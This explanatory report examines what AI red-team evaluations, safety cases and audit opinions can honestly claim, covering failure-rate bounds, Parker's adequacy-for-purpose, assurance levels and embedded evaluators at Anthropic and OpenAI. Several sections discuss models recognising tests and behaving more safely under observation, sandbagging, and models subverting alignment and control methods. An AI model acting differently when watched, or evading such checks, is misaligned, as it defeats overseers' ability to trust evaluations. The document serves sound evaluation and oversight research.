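The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is very nearly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 attempts the bound is about 1 in 1,000, which allows up to about 10,000 harmful answers in 10 million requests.

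The bound is the highest rate the result allows, not an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero. The 95 percent describes the test, which would catch 95 percent of models whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, because calculating that would require a starting point, as in the Bayes example.

The same test is much less able to catch rarer failures.

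| True failure rate | Harmful answers expected in 10 million requests | Chance that 3,000 attempts reveal at least one | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 95 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 26 percent | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3 percent | 299,572 |

After a clean run of 3,000 attempts, "the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts" and "the model fails less than once in 10,000" are both not falsified. If the first claim were false, the test would have had at least a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The test could easily have missed an error in the second claim, since a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass about three times out of four. The best reason for always attaching a number to "not falsified" is that the phrase applies equally to both claims.

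Even a severe test leaves some room for error. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, a critique of Mayo's measure, shows that testing with a fixed severity requirement does not converge on the right answer as data accumulate. For that, testers have to raise the required level as the sample grows. A developer that keeps the customary 95 percent for ever larger tests should not expect size alone to eliminate mistakes.

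### Concluding that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure for AI evaluations. Testers set a safety threshold *p*₀, such as 1 success in 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task. They then make *n* independent attempts, of which *k* succeed, and use a one-sided test to check whether *k* is low enough to conclude that the model's true success rate is below *p*₀. The conclusion is worded as "the model succeeds less often than *p*₀" instead of "the model cannot do it", because a finite number of attempts can support only the first claim.

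The paper derives exact tests for finite samples, along with power curves, which show the chance of reaching the conclusion at different true success rates. Power matters to developers as well as to the public. Suppose attempts to get a harmful answer from a model succeed 1 time in 10,000, ten times better than a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the rule requires no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts, the model will still fail 26 percent of the time. A rule that allows one harmful answer in about 4,750 attempts would be just as strict about models at the threshold, but the better model would pass about 92 percent of the time. One harmful answer in 4,750 attempts can therefore support the same claim as none in 3,000, even though it looks worse.

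Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version. As results come in, testers compare how well they fit two hypotheses, one that the success rate is at the threshold and the other that it is some way below. Testers stop when the comparison crosses a preset limit, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average for the same guarantees. Testers have to set the limits before testing because a team that stops whenever the results look good will clear too many dangerous models.

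Testing for many capabilities at once creates a similar problem. If a model is right at the threshold on ten independent dangerous tasks, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. The paper adapts two standard corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests can have at most a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and no successes allowed, that takes 5,296 attempts per task instead of 2,995.

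Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too weak to support the conclusions people drew from them. "We found no sign of it" would have been a fairer description than "it is absent".

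### What the bound assumes

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on independent attempts, a test with the same mix of requests as actual use, and full elicitation. All three are hard to achieve.

Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate many variants of each. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so 3,000 such prompts provide less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* measures how closely the results within a template agree. With 25 variants and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 unrelated ones. The bound then weakens to roughly 1 in 300, or about 34,000 harmful answers in 10 million requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*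 treats this correction as a first approximation, but agreement within templates certainly weakens the bound.

The same paper warns against counting every message from a skilled attacker as a separate attempt. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. For a second attempt, someone would have to start over without using what the first expert learned.

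The assumption about the mix of requests matters even more, because if it is wrong, no number of attempts can make up for it. Suppose 1 percent of real requests use a trick that the testers never thought of, and the trick always works. The model would give 100,000 harmful answers in 10 million requests, ten times the bound, and still pass every test that left out those requests.

Some evidence suggests that test prompts differ from real requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This counts only weakly against the tests, because the queries came from ordinary users and designers of adversarial tests are trying to imitate attackers. It is unknown whether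 they succeed, and the paper reports no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

A positive control would help with elicitation. Testers would try the same procedure on a model that they know will give the harmful answer if someone asks in the right way. If the procedure gets the answer from 90 percent of unsafe models like this one and only 10 percent of acceptably safe ones, a single failed run of the procedure on a new model favours safety by 9 to 1. The paper calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the procedure succeeded equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure on a new model would not be evidence of safety. According to the paper, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often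 their procedures succeed on them.

### How much evaluation awareness changes

In the Bayes example, a pass lost nearly all its value as evidence because an unsafe model could recognise the test. The 95 percent figure was an assumption, and the evidence so far supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed passages in which a model reasoned that it was being evaluated. This changed how often the model took covert actions. Because they changed the reasoning itself, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Aranguri and Bloom that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. That correlation fits the same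 explanation, but it could also arise if the right course is most obvious in the scenarios that look most like tests.

The effect of test awareness may depend on which kind of test a model recognises. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a capability test and recognising a refusal test, and associates the first with compliance. Awareness could therefore make a model look more dangerous in some tests and less dangerous in others.

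Finding out when a model is aware that it is being tested is also difficult. In EvalDetectBench, models could often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that asking does not show whether a model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

Reading a model's responses is not a much better way to detect whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models and found a pattern in each one's internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. They then collected 3,000 responses from each model to questions from an honesty test and used another model to check them for signs of test awareness. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed none. The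 internal signal and the written signs were barely correlated across prompts, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

The study shows that "the model never mentioned being tested" is weak evidence that the model did not notice, because looking for such mentions may have had little chance of revealing that it did. The study did not measure whether awareness made the models behave more safely. The internal pattern might also partly reflect the difference in style between test questions and everyday chat, so it doesn't prove that the models "knew" they were being tested in any richer sense.

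Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model had referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A developer with the same results could still have written "not falsified".

More attempts would not fix this. If an unsafe model recognises the test at the start and decides to behave well throughout, all 3,000 results follow from that one decision, and 3 million would add almost nothing. The zero-failure bound would fall to 1 in a million, but it would apply only to the model's behaviour under observation.

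### Three ways to report that nothing turned up

"No evidence of" is the weakest of the common phrases, because it is true even if nobody looked. Mayo lists "no evidence of risk is not evidence of no risk" among statistical slogans that have become clichés. The phrase is still useful when a report also describes the search. Without that description, readers can't tell whether nothing was found in 30 attempts or in 30,000.

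"Ruled out" is at the other extreme. Failing to elicit a harmful answer does not rule out that the model will ever give one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, says that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A developer can narrow the claim until the evidence supports it, for instance by saying that testing ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, for requests like those in the test. "Could not rule out" is much easier to justify, and the developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out misuse described accurately what they did not know.

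"Not found by a test able to find it" is clumsy, but the other two leave out whether the test was able to find anything. Mayo describes how such tests established an absence in research on kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes. Researchers treated the agents behind kuru and related diseases with ultraviolet light, boiling, hospital disinfectants and other treatments already known to destroy viruses and bacteria, and the agents survived. This was persuasive because at least one of the treatments should have worked if the agents contained nucleic acid. Substances that destroy proteins did work, and biologists eventually accepted that a protein alone could be infectious.

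The AI equivalent is to show that the same testers, with the same tools and time, can get the harmful answer from a model known to be capable of giving it. Calling a test "able" to find a failure also requires stating how rare that failure is, since the 3,000 attempts would probably find one that occurs 1 time in 1,000 but miss one that occurs 1 time in 10,000. For misuse, it also requires comparing the testers with the people who might attack the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that even testers who outperform amateurs might not match a government, and that if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, attackers will be in much the same position as the testers. A claim that was reasonable at release could then become unreasonable without any change in the model.

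The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a fuller argument that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable harm. The developer presents its test results and explains why the tests were sufficient, for example with evidence that the testers followed best practice against sandbagging and weak elicitation. The institute considers this a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It thinks confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold at which a system would need stronger safeguards, because a small testing error could then put the system on the wrong side of that threshold.

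## "Adequate for purpose" as a claim about a stated use

Climate models reproduce many features of the observed climate, and philosophers of climate science have disagreed about what these matches confirm. Lloyd (2009) argued that a varied record of matches, along with independent evidence for the models' assumptions, supports the models themselves. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that the matches might instead confirm hypotheses about whether a model is adequate for particular purposes.

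### Parker's account

Modellers know from the start that parts of their models are false, because they simplify some processes and leave others out. It therefore makes little sense to test whether such a model is true. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, warns that people who hear a model has been "confirmed" may trust all its results, including some that its simplifications make unreliable. If so, "confirmed", the word Oreskes and colleagues preferred, can cause the overconfidence they wanted to prevent.

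Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the weaker sense, a model is adequate on a single occasion if using it then achieves the purpose. Suppose a scientist uses a climate model to find out whether human emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and gets the right answer. The model was adequate that time, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. In the stronger sense, a model is adequate for a type of use, which Parker also calls a "context of use", if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Safety claims about released models nearly always need the stronger sense, since they cover a great many future replies.

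Specifying a type of use means saying who the users are, what method they follow and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to predict whether the surge will pass hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. They follow their usual method, their computers have power, and the climate is like today's. Calling the model adequate for this use implies nothing about how well it would work for other forecasters or in a much warmer climate.

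A model can be inadequate for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Very accurate equations may fail as an explanation if users find them too complex to follow. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching in a room that vibrates.

Most of Parker's examples are models that represent something else, such as the climate. A language model need not represent something else, but Parker means the definitions to cover other tools too, including hammers. In AI safety, the tool could be a language model, a safeguard on it, or the test itself.

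### How evidence bears on adequacy

The claim that a climate model is adequate for a certain use is either true or false, even though the model itself, on many accounts, is neither. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg similarly treats validation as confirming hypotheses about how a model relates to the world, and researchers' goals partly determine those hypotheses.

The most direct test of adequacy is to look at a sample of real uses and count how often they achieve the purpose. According to Parker, the strength of this evidence depends on the sample's size and on whether it is random or includes unusually easy or hard cases. Parker notes that one could also ask, as Mayo does, whether the claim of adequacy has passed a severe test.

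Direct tests are often impossible or undesirable. Nobody wants to wait for a nuclear reactor accident to learn whether a computer model can predict where the radioactive material would go. Scientists can test the model on how other materials spread in other places, but if the land around the reactor is more rugged, success elsewhere is only weak support. The 3,000 attempts in the poison-gas example are also an indirect test, because the testers are not the public. Monitoring the AI model after release would be more direct, but some of the harm might already have happened by then.

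Climate scientists have judged the same models differently for different purposes. Several models in the recent CMIP6 generation would have raised estimates of future warming well above those from decades of earlier research. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. Calling these models "validated" or "invalidated" would have hidden this difference.

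### What a complete claim includes

The claim "the safeguard is adequate" is incomplete until the developer states the use, the standard, the conditions, the period for which the claim holds, and who set the standard. Parker's definition covers the use and the conditions, and "very likely" stands in for part of the standard. The period matters because users and circumstances change. Readers also need to know who set the standard, because that person or company decided how much risk was acceptable.

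The 3,000 failed attempts can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another.

| Detail | Ranking two models | Bounding failures at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing which model to develop further | Deciding whether to open a public chat service |
| Standard | At most a 5 percent chance of such a result if the chosen model were no safer | Fewer than one harmful answer per million requests, at 95 percent confidence |
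| Conditions | Both models face the same kinds of request, with the same settings | Anyone can use the service, including people trying to defeat the safeguards |
| Period | Until either model changes | Until the model, its safeguards or attackers' methods change |
| Who set the standard | The research team | The company's leadership |
| Verdict on 3,000 clean attempts | Adequate if the other model gave at least five harmful answers | Inadequate |

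The figure of five comes from a short calculation. Suppose the other model gave five harmful answers in its own 3,000 attempts. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful answer, each of the five would have had an even chance of coming from either model, so the chance that all five came from the other model would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. With four harmful answers, the chance would be about 6 percent, which is too high to meet the standard. With twelve, it would be about 1 in 4,000, and the ranking would be hard to dispute for requests like those in the test. Rankings may also carry over to new conditions better than scores do, as they did when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

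The same 3,000 attempts are almost useless for the public service, because they would nearly always miss a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times what the standard allows.

Parker treats adequacy as yes or no but "fitness" as a matter of degree. Possible achievements are ranked from least acceptable to most desirable, and a tool is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement. The achievements here could be bounds of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A clean run of 3,000 attempts is adequate for the first two but not the third. A developer who reported this would tell readers more than one who wrote only "adequate".

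This is close to Rykiel's definition of "validated" as acceptable for an intended use, and Parker cites Rykiel among earlier supporters of the general view. The advantage of "adequate" is mostly that its everyday meaning is only "good enough", which invites people to ask "for what?", whereas "validated" can seem complete without a stated use.

### The FDA's version

A draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), sets out a procedure based on the same idea. It is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, and it doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs. The guidance defines credibility as trust in an AI model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence the company has collected. The context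 of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question.

The draft has seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and determines whether the model is adequate for that context.

Two invented examples show how the risk assessment works. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants an AI model to decide which participants can go home instead. The FDA rates the "model influence" as high because nothing else contributes to the decision. It also rates the "decision consequence" as high because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the overall risk is high.

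In the second example, an AI model examines images of vials to check that each holds the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for higher-risk models, so a model could meet the standard for one job but not another.

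By the same reasoning, a chat model's refusals would need less evidence if a separate filter also checked every reply for poison-gas instructions. The consequence of a mistake would be just as serious, but preventing it would depend less on the refusals. This assumes the filter and the model don't make the same mistakes.

The draft also says that if a person works with the AI model, the company should evaluate the two as a team, not just the model. Companies should monitor performance, because it can change when new inputs differ from the training data, and some changes may require repeating parts of the assessment.

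The draft is not binding, and the FDA has marked it "Not for Implementation". In 2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed it as awaiting finalization. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had raised doubts about how quickly the agency's wider AI plans would proceed. The draft is therefore good evidence that a regulator can write a procedure for judging adequacy, but it doesn't show whether the procedure works.

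### Who decides what is good enough

Two developers could each run 3,000 test attempts without a failure and describe the results differently. One requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and calls its results adequate for release, while the other requires at most one in a million and calls its results inadequate. Their evidence is identical, but anyone who saw only the two words would think the first model was safer. Critics can fairly say that "adequate" leaves the hard question to whoever set the standard.

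Parker's account limits the choice of standard a little. The required likelihood of success can depend on the purpose's importance, and evaluators should take more care when wrongly accepting a model could do serious damage. This counts against a loose standard for poison gas, but it doesn't settle whether the standard should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. That choice requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable and what benefits would justify it.

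Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use an adequacy-for-purpose view to explain how scientific assessment can accommodate value judgements. They suggest that an assessment may need to include goals not traditionally regarded as scientific. Protecting the public could then be part of the stated purpose, where others could see and dispute it. This is a good reply to the charge that "adequate" hides value judgements, but only if the developer publishes the purpose, and it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

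Under the FDA's draft, the company proposes the context of use and a plan, and the FDA encourages it to discuss both with the agency before doing the work. Either the company or the FDA can then conclude that the evidence is insufficient. An AI developer that sets its own standard and judges its own results has no second party to do this. It can still use the word "adequate" honestly if it adds that the standard is its own.

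### Lowering the standard until the model passes

Another philosopher, Joel Katzav, objected that Parker's approach sets too high a standard for climate models, because it is often unclear whether they can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. Katzav proposed asking instead whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly meaning that there is no good reason to think they couldn't happen. Parker replied that this is simply adequacy for an easier purpose, and suggested more generally that evaluators who can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose could ask whether it is adequate for a related, easier one.

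This seems sensible for climate science, but it also gives developers a way to pass any test. The FDA's draft similarly allows a company whose evidence falls short to add other evidence, assess the model more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

Suppose a developer requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and 3 of the 3,000 attempts produce the harmful answer. The result doesn't meet the requirement, but it does support a bound of about 1 in 390 at 95 percent confidence. The developer can legitimately report that bound, because the calculation doesn't depend on the requirement. But if the developer then changes the standard to 1 in 350 and announces that the safeguard is adequate, the announcement is uninformative, because a standard chosen this way could be made to fit almost any result.

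Parker's view offers some protection, because the easier purpose has to be one that people are actually interested in, and a new purpose calls for a new claim. A company that gives up on a public service and offers the model only to a few vetted laboratories has changed the use and may have good reasons for a looser standard, but the use stays the same if the company keeps the public service and changes only the number in the standard. Readers can tell these cases apart if the company reports the original purpose and standard along with the revised ones.

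### Models without a single purpose

The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses, which makes "adequate" hard to apply, just as it did "validated". Wallis (2026) raises a similar problem about scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from research on microbes, Wallis argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who generate them are separate from the people who use them. Wallis is criticizing an account by Bokulich and Parker (2021), who extend Parker's view from models to data in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*. AI developers are often separated in the same way from the businesses that build on their models.

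Under Parker's view, evaluators can ask what range of purposes a model is adequate for instead of reaching a single verdict on it. They can also study its general performance first and connect the results to purposes later. A developer could therefore publish its measurements and let each business judge whether the model is adequate for its own service. This works less well for misuse, because people who plan to misuse a model won't evaluate it on the public's behalf.

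In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on a "competency assessment" for medical devices that use generative AI, loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Developers would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) notes that the paper is not guidance. The comparison with doctors is attractive because a medical licence covers far more cases than any examination could include. Granting such a broad licence depends on examination performance being a good guide to the other cases, which is in doubt for AI models.

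Even under this broader approach, the agency would keep approval tied to particular uses. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), companies could submit a file about an AI model, but the file would not authorise the model for any use in a device. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

In the poison-gas example, the developer can avoid much of the difficulty by making the claim about the safeguard instead of the model. The model may have no single purpose, but the safeguard was built to stop people from getting certain instructions through a certain service, and the developer can state a standard for that.

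## "Assured" in safety cases and audit opinions

A developer who calls a safeguard "adequate" is describing it, while "assured" adds that somebody has examined the grounds for that description and will vouch for them. In everyday English, "assure" can mean to make certain of a result, but it can also mean to tell a nervous passenger that the flight will be fine, which takes no evidence. Safety engineers and auditors have each developed ways of tying the word to evidence.

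### Confidence in a safety case

Britain made safety cases central to offshore regulation after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that its installation is safe enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept the argument. The operator must explain why its precautions suit its own hazards, so following a list of general rules is not enough.

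The argument starts from a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. In the poison-gas example, the top claim might be that the chat service will give the harmful answer to fewer than one request in a million over the next six months. The 3,000 failed attempts aren't enough to support this claim. The developer might add that a separate filter catches most harmful replies, that the model and the filter rarely fail on the same requests, and that staff notice new tricks within days and can block them soon afterwards.

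Counting the model's own refusals, the argument has five premises. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent, because the five 5 percent chances of error can add up to 25 percent. If the premises are independent, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To guarantee 95 percent confidence in the whole argument, the developer would need to be 99 percent sure of each premise. A developer can therefore truthfully say "Every part of our case is well supported" when there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one premise is false.

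Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers. They want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Engineers then have to state assumptions they might otherwise leave out. They also separate claims about something measured from claims about something useful. In the example, the result of the 3,000 attempts is a measured claim and the bound on failures in use is a useful one, so the case needs a separate claim stating the assumptions that connect them.

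They then ask whether anything could still overturn the case. They use "defeater", a term from the philosophy of knowledge, for a reason to doubt a claim or the argument behind it. Assessors search for defeaters, record them in the case and investigate each one. Ideally they stop only when they can't imagine any new information that would change their decision.

A doubt about the 3,000 attempts may be removed, confirmed or left unresolved. If a grader might have missed a harmful answer, someone else can reread every reply, and finding no harmful answers would largely remove the doubt. If the testers built their prompts from a few dozen templates, the developer has to weaken its claim, perhaps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300. If the model might have recognised the test, current methods may not settle the matter, and the doubt stays in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such residual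 doubts if assessors judge the remaining risk acceptable, but that judgement would be hard to justify here if the harm were severe.

The search for objections depends on the ability of the people doing it. If a team can't think of another objection, its argument may be sound, or the team may have run out of ideas.

Confidence can also grow when several lines of evidence support the same claim. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, is organised much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence together support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the models in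 question, and its alignment assessment of them. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each one cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their previous value. Four independent lines would together cut the odds to 1/81 of where they started, but four that depend on the same mistaken assumption may be worth little more than one, or nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That could weaken the alignment assessment, and also the experience with earlier models, to the extent that Anthropic learned about those models through tests.

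### Two forms of audit opinion

ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for auditors' work on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's emissions figures. An assurance engagement has a party responsible for the subject, an independent practitioner who examines it, and users who will rely on the conclusion. The practitioner needs criteria that the users can also see.

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. An auditor who gives it expresses a positive opinion, for instance that a statement is correct "in all material respects". A material error is one that could change users' decisions. An auditor who gives limited assurance has done substantially less work and says only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. The standard doesn't attach a percentage to either level.

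Suppose the developer in the poison-gas example publishes this statement: "None of 3,000 independent attempts succeeded, which meets our requirement of fewer than one success in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence." An auditor giving reasonable assurance could write: "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." An auditor giving limited assurance could write: "Based on our interviews and a check of selected records, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is materially wrong."

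The difference in work can be large. If one of the 3,000 replies was harmful and the grader missed it, the result supports a bound of only about 1 in 630 and the company has not met its requirement, so a single grading error is material. An auditor who rereads 300 replies chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of finding that error, and would have to reread 2,850 to have a 95 percent chance. Rereading 300 might be a sensible part of a limited engagement, but it could hardly justify a positive opinion on this statement. Even an auditor who reread every reply would also have to look for attempts that the company had left out.

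The negative form has the same weakness as "not falsified", but the auditor must also summarise the work done in the report and warn that it was less extensive than reasonable assurance requires.

Both opinions concern the company's statement. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a report of 3,000 blunt requests is accurate, even if the test was easy. So "independently assured" is incomplete unless the developer also states what the auditor examined and the level of assurance. An auditor could also give an opinion on a forecast about the next 10 million requests, but it would usually cover only whether the assumptions were reasonable and the calculation followed from them, not whether the forecast would come true.

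Auditors also have set forms for bad news. They can give a qualified opinion, which accepts a statement except for a named problem, or an adverse opinion, which rejects it. If they couldn't get enough evidence, they can issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model kept referring to being tested did something similar. AI developers have no equivalent convention for their own reports, where readers can easily overlook a missing conclusion.

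### Assurance levels for AI companies

Auditing's two levels of assurance indicate how much work lies behind an opinion, but they were not designed for AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). An audit's level depends largely on how much the auditors see for themselves rather than take on the company's word.

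At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, information security and how managers make safety decisions. They may need to interview staff and have access to the inside of models, training processes, and records of computing use and governance. At the highest level, auditors should be able to rule out material deception by the company.

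Applied to the 3,000 attempts, the levels might permit statements like these.

| Level | Basis | What auditors might say | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about one system | "According to the records we received, no attempt succeeded." | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | "We checked the result against other internal records and examined how managers used it." | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
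| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | "We tested the main assumptions behind the result ourselves." | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception | "The company did not conceal successful attempts from us." | Not yet feasible |

Under this scheme, no auditor in early 2026 could have ruled out that a company had hidden its worst results. A developer that advertised an AAL-1 audit as proof of its honesty would be misrepresenting what that level means.

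Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it, or if people start to use it differently. Under this recommendation, "assured" would need a date and a list of conditions, much as "adequate" does.

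The proposal's many contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted it. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendation that companies commission such audits, but it doesn't affect the distinction between what auditors have checked and what they have accepted on trust.

### Evaluators inside the companies

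By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests can't assess the harm a model might do earlier, while employees are using it, or the many risks that depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model.

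On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

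Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information privately and publish their reasoned conclusions, roughly as financial auditors do. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

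*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days later, but the reviewers worked for METR under the older terms, agreed before the announcement. Their "relatively lightweight" review was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can still use the review to judge whether Anthropic's argument follows from the evidence it presents, but not whether that evidence is complete.

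OpenAI has introduced safety cases for its most capable models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also requires a review before staff use a research model and again before its release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

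Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. OpenAI has divided the question into four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these methods.
- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
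- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims would fit naturally into a safety case. The last would support the second and third by helping to show that the tests and monitoring could have detected subversion.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Financial auditors also obtain written statements from managers, but their standards don't treat such statements alone as sufficient evidence. An attestation would likewise show that OpenAI vouches for the information, without showing that Apollo has checked it.

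Among the other assessors, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. In auditing terms, that work may be useful advice to OpenAI, but it would not count as assurance to the public.

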